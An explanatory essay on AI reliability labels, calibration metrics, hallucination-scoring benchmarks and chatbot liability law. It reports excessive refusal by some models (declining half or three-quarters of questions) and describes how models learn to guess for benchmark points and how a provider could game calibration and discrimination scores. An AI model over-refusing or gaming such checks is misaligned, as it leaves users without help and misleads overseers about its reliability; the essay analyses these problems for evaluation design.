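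Whether AI made or altered something is a fairly simple question, but to address it the EU has produced a legal duty, a code, some 50 pages of guidelines and an icon that is optional for publishers. A symbol for reliability would need all of that and a way to measure reliability.

China, South Korea and California also have laws on disclosing the origin of AI-generated content, but none of these laws requires anyone to check whether the content is true. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file data. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users about generative AI and to label what it produces. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for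 detecting them, but it doesn't cover text.

### Source attributes in American hospitals

The United States has more experience of requiring developers to provide facts about AI systems, though for hospital software and not public chatbots. The HTI-1 rule from ONC (2024), the federal health department's technology office, revised the certification requirements for software that supports medical decisions. The rule covers developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health software. Such a tool might estimate which patients are likely to return to hospital within a month. Developers must now provide "source attributes", which are facts about how a tool works and how its makers developed, trained and validated it. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide to clinical AI, puts the number of source attributes at 31.

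The HHS rule aimed to give doctors and nurses a consistent baseline of information about the algorithms they use. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, so the rule had a wide reach. It is probably the closest existing model for mandatory system-level disclosure, because developers must provide a specified set of facts to have their software certified.

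The same office now proposes to drop the source attributes. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, would do this by revising one of the certification criteria for health software. It would also revise six others and remove 34 of the 60. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Comments closed on 27 February 2026, and the office still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* had advised developers not to remove anything until the rule was final.

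"Lack of demonstrated clinical utility" is a serious criticism, but it doesn't mean the disclosures failed. The requirement was less than two years old when the office proposed to drop it. A clinical benefit would also be hard to demonstrate, because the documents may have their main effect months before treatment, when a hospital decides which tool to buy. Still, supporters of compulsory disclosure can't point to evidence that patients did better because of it. If no measurable benefit has been shown from giving professionals 31 facts about a hospital tool, it is reasonable to doubt that giving the public four headings about a chatbot will do much.

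### Who reads these pages

Most people probably won't read standard facts about each system. IMDA itself notes that consumers rarely read terms of service or privacy policies, and they could easily ignore an info card behind a small icon too. Someone with chest pain, for example, won't stop to read about how the chatbot performed in tests.

But a page can help people who never open it if somebody else reads it. A journalist can put 20 assistants' error rates in one table, and a provider that comes last has a reason to improve. A regulator can test a published claim and act if it is false, which is much harder with a vague impression of competence. IMDA relies on this reasoning when it says the public can measure providers against their stated commitments, though somebody would have to audit them.

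The best evidence of such readers comes from hospitals. The guide to clinical AI requires the source attributes on its checklist for hospitals considering a new tool. It also reports that the federal rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt "model cards", standard summaries of an AI system, for their own documentation. This shows that buyers ask for standard facts when they can get them, but not that they then buy better tools.

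A hospital also differs from a person at home. It chooses on behalf of thousands of patients, has staff who can read technical documents, and can refuse to sign a contract. Someone who downloads a free chatbot has nobody to do this for them and depends on journalists and consumer groups, who need figures they can compare. This is a particular problem for Singapore's approach. If experts are the real audience, the chance that ordinary users might not want numbers is little reason to leave them out. A table of 20 cards that all say "may make mistakes" would be useless to those experts.

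An average can mislead experts as well. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 882 of 900 routine health questions, but only 68 of 100 questions about drug interactions. The provider can truthfully publish an overall accuracy of 95%, although almost a third of the answers about interactions are wrong. A rule that required separate results for each topic would reveal this. A patient who saw the 68% would have good reason to ask a pharmacist, though she still couldn't tell whether her own answer was correct.

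## The case against standard indicators

An assistant that gets almost a third of its answers about drug interactions wrong could protect a patient without any label if it responded "I don't know" and referred her to a pharmacist. If models are learning to do this, a law that requires badges or percentages may lock in a poor design just as a better one arrives. Even a perfect badge would also leave customers to sort good advice from bad, and some critics would rather make the company improve its advice or pay for the damage.

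### The risk of freezing the wrong design

If a government had required every provider in 2024 to copy Gemini's green and orange highlights, every assistant would now use the same ambiguous orange. Google, which seems to have dropped the highlights, would have had to keep them.

The design studio Projects by IF recommends using confidence displays only after thoroughly assessing the context, and fitting them to it, which is almost the opposite of using a common badge. The studio also expects confidence displays to lose meaning over time, and compares them to the padlock in browser address bars, which other icons are now replacing.

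A badge is also only one way of expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known academic, and the model is sure of the season but not the day. "Sometime in autumn" is a better answer than "30 September (low confidence)", but a law about badges would do nothing to encourage it. And if a model declined every question on which it was less than 90% sure, a badge for at least 90% confidence would appear on every answer, and users would learn nothing new from it.

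### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A finished product can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know".

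Developers refine their models and compare them with others on standard tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three more right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite giving 27 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer of fair quality that contained false statements.

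They propose that the instructions for each question tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9. The honest model in the example would still score 70, while the guesser would fall to −170.

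Because the instructions state the confidence target, a good model can answer more readily at 50% than at 90%. An auditor can check whether it adjusts by comparing its error rates at different targets, without seeing a confidence figure. Kalai and his colleagues want this scoring in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. They argue that extra tests for hallucination would achieve little while the main ones still rewarded guessing.

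The proposal concerns tests rather than labelling laws, but it supports the case for waiting. If developers train models to guess, a badge would at best tell users that an answer was a guess, while better test scoring might stop the model from guessing.

### What happened next

Some testers soon adopted this kind of scoring. In November, 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining. Scores run from −100 to 100. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

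Providers made this progress without a labelling law, but it is hard to say how much the new scoring contributed, because a model that knows more will also score higher.

The leading models still behave very differently when they don't know an answer. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon, which came top, got about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right but about 22 wrong. Gemini is therefore the better choice for checking a drug dose, though someone playing a pub quiz might prefer Claude.

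The company's overall ranking of models has changed too. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know", and added AA-Omniscience. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the new test's weights in version 5.0 as 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination, up from the 8% and 4% that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in June. Even the 5% weight can make guessing lower a model's score. A model that knows 60 answers in 100 and declines the rest would earn 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guessed the other 40 and got 10 right, it would earn 7 points, all for accuracy.

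Researchers are also testing whether models decline to answer, and training them to do so. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, using a four-point penalty equivalent to an 80% target. The providers don't know about the penalty, so the test measures how the products normally behave. *KARL* (2026) describes a method for training models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and evaluates them with a score that penalises both false answers and excessive caution.

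Excessive caution is a problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave accurate answers equally often, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions, compared with 59% for Gemma, because Llama declined more often. However, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and an assistant that did that in ordinary use would be annoying and sometimes useless. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines should at least tell users where to find the answer.

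How cautious an assistant should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that no single threshold suits creative writing, medicine and law. He rescored eight older models on a factual test. When each wrong answer lost one point, OpenAI's o1-preview came first. When each lost two points, it fell to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet came first despite answering only 6% of the questions correctly, because it had declined to answer 75% of them. A regulator who chose one threshold for a common badge would in effect also choose which model ranked first.

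Ravikumar suggests publishing results for a range of penalties, so people can pick the one that fits their situation. Those results would fit better in a table of facts about each system than in a badge on each answer. He also limits his proposal to questions with short, definite answers, and notes that much of the unreliability in real products occurs in long answers and conversations. Existing tests would therefore be a weak basis for a badge on a page of medical advice.

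These are good arguments against prescribing a particular badge now, but much weaker ones against common tests. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state their thresholds, because developers would otherwise struggle to agree on the right ones. A government could require every provider to publish error rates at targets of 50% and 90%, while leaving providers free to experiment with links, colours, hedges and refusals. If one design proved clearly better, the government could standardise it later.

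### Disclosure as a substitute for protection

The objection in principle owes most to two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred laws in just three US states that required one party to give information to another, such as a lender to a borrower. They reviewed research on whether such laws work and concluded that the laws regularly fail. For a disclosure to help, legislators must choose the right facts, companies must present them properly, and people must read, understand and use them. A failure at any stage can make the disclosure useless.

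Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can do harm. It distracts people from more useful information, and it helps educated people most, although they need it least. It also costs small companies more per customer, because much of the cost is fixed. If testing for a common AI badge cost £2 million a year, a provider with 100 million users would pay 2p per user, while one with 100,000 would pay £20.

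The most serious objection to standard indicators is that disclosure can weaken other protections. An American court can strike out an oppressive contract term, often partly because the company hid it. The customer loses that argument if the company disclosed the term as the law required. An AI provider could similarly use a "low confidence" badge to argue that a patient who followed its dangerous advice had been warned. Legislators might also feel that they had dealt with the problem and never require safer advice.

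The two professors allow some exceptions, accepting that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. Four years later, in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) made a stronger claim, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The earlier position is easier to defend, because one success is enough to refute the later one.

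Like a restaurant grade, an AI badge is short and visible at the moment of decision, so the critique applies less strongly to badges than to Singapore's info cards. But a diner sees one grade per restaurant, while someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day would see more than 7,000 badges a year and would probably stop noticing them.

Other scholars replied in *The Regulatory Review*. One wrote that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreached by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work, and another questioned whether its failures justified dismissing it everywhere. A third agreed that disclosure usually fails but blamed governments for using it as a "fig leaf" instead of regulating markets. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) likewise urge policymakers to ask which problems need a serious response and what would help.

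### Making companies answer for their chatbots

For AI, one such response is to make companies liable for bad advice. The best-known precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

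The Air Canada chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so it had a crude grounding indicator. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

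This supports the view that companies shouldn't be able to leave the checking to customers, but the ruling has limits. Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so the ruling didn't settle whether suitable terms would have protected it. And an airline should know its own refund policy, whereas a general assistant answers questions about almost anything. In a message to fellow legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

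PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for fabricated answers from their chatbots. But OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a defamation suit in Georgia that arose after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that the radio host Mark Walters faced an embezzlement claim. One of the court's several reasons was that ChatGPT displayed warnings about possible errors. Walters's claim was of a different kind from Moffatt's, but the ruling shows that a warning can help a provider in court, much as Ben-Shahar and Schneider feared.

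Supporters of labels can reply that liability comes too late. Moffatt waited 15 months for about C$800, and that case was unusually easy because there was a screenshot of the advice and the tribunal could calculate the loss exactly. A patient who stopped taking a medicine on an AI's advice might have no record of the advice and no easily calculated loss, and might die before being able to sue.

Liability also deters companies only if enough victims file claims. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 1,000 customers C$650 each. If five of them win what Moffatt won, the company pays about C$4,000 for C$650,000 of harm. Larger awards would deter companies more, but they could also make assistants too cautious, because a company is much more likely to pay for a wrong answer than for a refusal.

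A label can also strengthen a claim. Suppose a provider defines "high confidence" as right at least 95% of the time, and tests show that only 80% of those answers are correct. By the tribunal's reasoning, a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and that duty should cover the label.

But the badge is a promise about the answers as a group, so one wrong answer isn't enough to prove that the provider broke that promise. A regulator with hundreds of test results could prove it far more easily. A "low confidence" badge might even weaken a victim's claim, because in a case like Moffatt's the customer must have reasonably relied on the advice. Legislators could prevent this by stating that showing the required badge is no defence. Badges would then help people avoid some harm, and liability would pay for some of the rest.

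### Where the positions part

The case for a mandatory common badge needs encouraging answers to all the questions below. The case for publishing facts about each system depends mainly on those about measurement and enforcement, and the case for liability depends least on the answers.

- Can testers measure reliability in the same way for every provider? If they can't, a common badge could hide the very differences that it should reveal.
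- Have common labels worked elsewhere? Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that successes like the restaurant grades are rare, and the record of chemical and food labels is a good test of that.
- Do indicators help people accept correct AI answers and reject wrong ones? If they don't, the effort would be better spent on accuracy.
- How do readers misread them? A well-calibrated badge could still do harm if people thought it meant that someone had checked the answer.
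- Can anyone police them, or would providers simply grade themselves?

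## Can reliability be measured the same way for every provider?

Outsiders can check a published error rate by asking an assistant enough questions, but a confidence badge requires estimating how likely a particular answer is to be right before anyone has checked it. Providers can make this estimate in at least three ways, which often give different results even for the same model. Checking whether a source supports an answer takes longer, but outsiders can do it without the provider's help.

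### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant correctly answers 1869. The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The developer can add an instruction such as "give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct", and the model writes "1869, 95". The developer can also send the finished answer back and ask how likely it is to be true, which researchers call P(True). Anyone who can send the model text can do this, including a regulator or a journalist. But the model generates the "95" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure may reflect how people usually write about confidence more than anything about this answer.

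A developer can also read the model's token probabilities. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the developer takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescales them to add up to 100%, and uses the figure for the chosen letter. For a written answer, the developer has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 95%, a date given as a single token scores 95%, while a ten-token sentence giving the same date scores about 60%. A sentence will also score low if the model could phrase it in several ways, even if every phrasing gives the same date.

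Outsiders usually can't use this method. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that commercial providers typically withhold the necessary data from developers who pay to use their models. If a provider based its badge on token probabilities, nobody else could reproduce the figure.

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten give 1869, two give 1859 and one gives 1871, the agreement is 70%. For longer answers, a second model groups those that mean the same thing. A related measure, semantic entropy, rises as the answers spread across more meanings. This method needs only ordinary access to the model, but ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one.

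Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree doesn't catch a mistake the model makes every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 99 usable trivia questions, then asked each model every question three more times. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. The same happened on two of Sonnet's eight errors. A badge based on agreement would have given those six wrong answers its highest rating.

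### Why good calibration isn't enough

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. In each group, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

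Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*. An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

The Brier score works on individual answers instead of groups:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

In this formula, *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36. Lower scores are better on both measures.

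Suppose two perfectly calibrated assistants each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The constant assistant attaches "80%" to every answer. The selective assistant marks 80 answers "95%", of which 76 are right, and 20 answers "20%", of which 4 are right.

| | Constant assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 |
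| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

A user with time to check 20 answers would find 16 of the 20 errors by checking those the selective assistant marked "20%". With the constant assistant, she could only pick 20 answers at random and would find about four errors. The constant assistant's label gives its overall accuracy, which the provider could have published once on a web page, but doesn't help her identify the wrong answers.

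The last row of the table shows AUROC, a measure of discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score does favour the selective assistant, but a regulator could not rely on it alone because it also rewards plain accuracy. An assistant that is right 99% of the time and always says "99%" has a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than the selective assistant's, even though its identical labels don't help users find its errors. A regulated score would need to report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately.

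### How a provider could game the scores

A provider can achieve excellent calibration without any ability to recognise mistakes. It can do this by measuring its assistant's average accuracy on the kind of questions the regulator uses and attaching that figure to every answer. The health assistant in the earlier example was right on 95% of questions overall but only 68% of those about drug interactions. If it marked every answer "95%", its calibration error on the full test would be zero, but the label would be 27 points too high for a patient asking about an interaction.

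Honest developers adjust their figures in a similar way. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini to report confidence based on agreement between its own answers. Raw agreement overstated accuracy, so they looked up how often answers with each level of agreement were right and trained the model on that figure instead. On school maths problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04, but AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.76. Across their tests, the adjustment reduced calibration error by 0.27 and left discrimination essentially unchanged. The correction is useful because it gives users a more accurate confidence figure, but a big improvement in calibration is not evidence that a model has become better at spotting its own errors.

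Discrimination can be gamed too. Suppose the constant assistant's provider adds 20 nonsense answers to the test results and marks them "0%". Calibration error stays at zero, because none of the nonsense is right. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the right answers now have higher confidence scores than half of the wrong ones, but users gain nothing. A provider could get a similar effect from a test that mixed simple sums with impossible trivia, since almost any model can give the sums higher confidence.

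Refusals complicate this further. Tao and colleagues treat "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence when they calculate AUROC, but leave it out of the calibration error. That is sensible for research, but in a regulated test a provider could raise its AUROC by making its assistant refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the calibration error wouldn't show how often it had refused. Publishing the refusal rate with the other figures would expose this.

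The regulator would also have to choose the questions and keep most of them secret, because a provider that had the questions could train on the answers.

### How much the method matters

Even if no provider games the test, two providers could swap places in a reliability ranking depending on how the tester asks the models for their confidence. Meyer and colleagues' results show this for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which answered the same trivia questions.

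| Method | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet ECE | DeepSeek AUROC | Sonnet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Asked afterwards, P(True) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

DeepSeek looks better calibrated if the model states its confidence with the answer, and Sonnet looks better if the tester asks afterwards. With so few errors per model, small differences in the table mean little. But DeepSeek's calibration error is more than four times as high under one method as under another, so a regulator couldn't let each provider choose its own method.

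Confidence scores also depend on how the question about confidence is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it in two other ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a "high confidence" badge started at 80%, about 40 to 90 of every 1,000 answers would gain or lose it because of a change in a prompt that users never see.

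The answer key can be wrong too. Automatic marking initially put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, and checking the supposed errors by hand raised it to 91%. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. When the key is wrong, automatic marking can count a confident correct answer as overconfidence. An error of five points in the key would be large enough to obscure the calibration errors of 0.03 and 0.05 in the table.

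These were easy questions, and harder ones produce much worse figures. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions. It got about 20% right on SimpleQA, the hardest, and nearly 60% on another. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the calibration error was around 0.3 on all three sets. Measuring confidence by the agreement between sampled answers reduced the error to 0.11 on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. On SimpleQA, the agreement method's error was 0.26, hardly better than the stated number's, and its discrimination was worse, at 0.73 compared with 0.81. So a regulator can't simply pick one method as the best for every case.

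A model's stated confidence is also only weakly related to its token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compares the two in 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using eight classification tasks and two tasks in which models write their own answers. For individual classification questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall in step. The correlation is weak partly because models' confidence ratings bunch together. If a model answers "9 out of 10" to nearly everything, those ratings can't show which answers have lower token probabilities.

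A low correlation doesn't show which of the two figures is closer to the truth, because token probabilities are often badly calibrated too. Two other results from the same experiments are more worrying for a labelling scheme. The versions trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use in an assistant, had a calibration error of 0.29 for stated confidence, compared with 0.19 for the base models. When the researchers put criticism, praise or an irrelevant remark before the question, stated confidence rose and its link to the token probabilities weakened. A user who began by thanking the assistant might therefore see a higher figure than one who didn't.

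### Whether better calibration carries over to medicine and law

Training can make a model's stated confidence much more reliable on familiar types of question. Before Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, its confidence on the school maths problems was off by 75 points on average, and its AUROC was 0.53, hardly better than chance. After training, its confidence was off by 4 points and its AUROC was 0.76. Its accuracy barely changed across the tests, so the gain came from better reporting of doubt.

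The researchers then trained the model on maths, trivia and academic questions together, and tested it on subjects it hadn't practised. Calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. It rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When the researchers added a second exercise, in which the model chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, the error fell to 0.15 on both medical and legal questions. On TruthfulQA it fell to 0.13, which was still higher than the 0.10 before training.

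An average miss of 15 points is too large for a badge with a threshold of 90%. The model's confidence scores also remained weak at separating right from wrong legal answers, with an AUROC of 0.66 after the combined training. This means that, given one right and one wrong legal answer, the model would give the right one more confidence about two times in three. In medicine the AUROC was 0.79, which might be good enough to decide which answers a pharmacist should check first, but not to tell a patient that an answer needs no checking.

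The two models in the study, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current assistants may do better. Regulators would still face the same difficulty, because a provider could train its model on the subjects in the official test and get a good score that didn't extend to other subjects. For this reason, a model certified on trivia shouldn't be treated as certified for medicine.

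### Whether "probably" means anything

Words such as "probably" and "I think" could serve as confidence indicators without any badge, but they would need to track the chance that the answer is right, or at least how consistently the model gives it. In ordinary use they seem to do neither very well. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) scored three small open models on how well the firmness of their wording matched the agreement between their repeated answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no relationship. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Telling them to express uncertainty raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59.

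A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example with "perhaps" always signalling 80% agreement, and readers could in principle learn that usage. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They calculated the average agreement behind each hedge on some of the questions and used it to predict the agreement behind the same hedge on others. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on similar questions and by 26 points on a different set. A reader who had learned what level of agreement "likely" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers would therefore be badly misled in another subject.

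Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of agreement, which made that level easy to predict. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, although much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers could perhaps learn that a hedged answer is less reliable than an unhedged one, but not that an answer with "possibly" is less reliable than one with "probably".

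Providers also differ in how often their models hedge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. An AI model labelled the answers, and a second one put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. The researchers didn't count hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may be better at noticing mistakes or may just hedge more about everything. Either way, an answer without a hedge can't be interpreted the same way for every provider.

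A common vocabulary for expressing confidence looks technically feasible. Eikema and colleagues took a scale based on how people interpret such words, in which "likely" covers 55–70% and "very likely" covers 80–90%, and trained models to choose the word that matched the agreement between their own answers. The best version of each model then scored between 0.71 and 0.79. They tested one model on two further sets of trivia questions, and the gain carried over almost completely. A regulator could publish such a scale and require every provider to train on it. However, the words would be based on how consistently a model gives an answer, so a model that repeated a myth every time would still label it "certain".

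### One correct answer and sixteen

A published error rate avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on the model's self-assessment. But testers have to decide how many times to ask each question. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

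GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right and got all 16 right for 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0% on the same measures. A buyer might reasonably ignore the gap of under seven points on single tries, but the gap on consistency, the share of families with all 16 right, is 29 points. The top five models averaged about 86% on consistency, although each got at least 95.6% of single tries right.

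A model with a 1% chance of error on each try would get 16 in a row right only 85% of the time. Both figures are valid measures of its reliability. Someone who asks one question cares about the single try, while a company processing thousands of invoices with it cares about consistency. A common standard would have to require both figures or specify which one to report.

On average across models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Checking whether repeated answers agree would be a good way to flag the questions with mixed results, but it would help with the questions a model always got wrong only if the wrong answers differed from each other.

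Scores on the test also depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency was 35% at a low level of reasoning effort and 68% at its highest. A provider could enter its model for an official test at the highest setting and then serve its free users at a faster, cheaper setting. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on consistency, but would have scored 67.4% if the researchers had not counted refusals as failures.

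These figures shouldn't go on a label for everyday use. The Google researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. More than half of the questions include a picture, and misreading pictures accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. A regulator could copy the procedure, including the practice of keeping most questions secret. The researchers published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private.

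### How to test a citation

To measure grounding, a tester splits the answer into separate claims. "The canal opened in 1869 and is 193 km long" contains two. The tester then opens the page cited for each claim, finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. People can do this, or a second AI model can do it faster. Either way, the tester needs only the assistant's answer and the pages it links to, not access to the assistant's workings.

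The same answer can get two different grounding scores. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them have citations, and the cited pages support six of those eight. The provider can say that 75% of its citations support the claims they are attached to, while a critic can say that sources support only 60% of the answer's claims. If the provider removed the two bad citations but kept the claims, its score would rise to 100% and the critic's would stay at 60%. A common grounding score would have to count the unsourced claims.

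Each step can fail. Splitting a sentence may remove a qualification that made it true. A page may have changed since the assistant read it, or be behind a paywall. The final judgement is also harder to automate than it seems. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 claims about well-known people and Claude Sonnet 5 check them against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and changed 15 to supported or unsettled, so an automatic test would have reported four times as many contradictions as there were. This study used Wikipedia rather than DeepSeek's own citations, but the final step is the same.

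The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study the two organisations coordinated across 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then assessed 2,709 answers, checking among other things whether the sources an assistant gave supported its claims.

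They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. With around 675 answers per assistant, chance might shift each figure by three or four points, or somewhat more because the answers share the same 30 questions. Chance can't explain the gap between Gemini and the others. In one case, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France, but the link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

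The sourcing category is broader than a regulator would want, as it includes unsupported claims, false or unverifiable attributions and answers with no sources. A reader can see that a source is missing, but will notice a false citation only by opening it. The journalists also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have encouraged false attributions. The journalists also had some reason to be strict, because they were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work.

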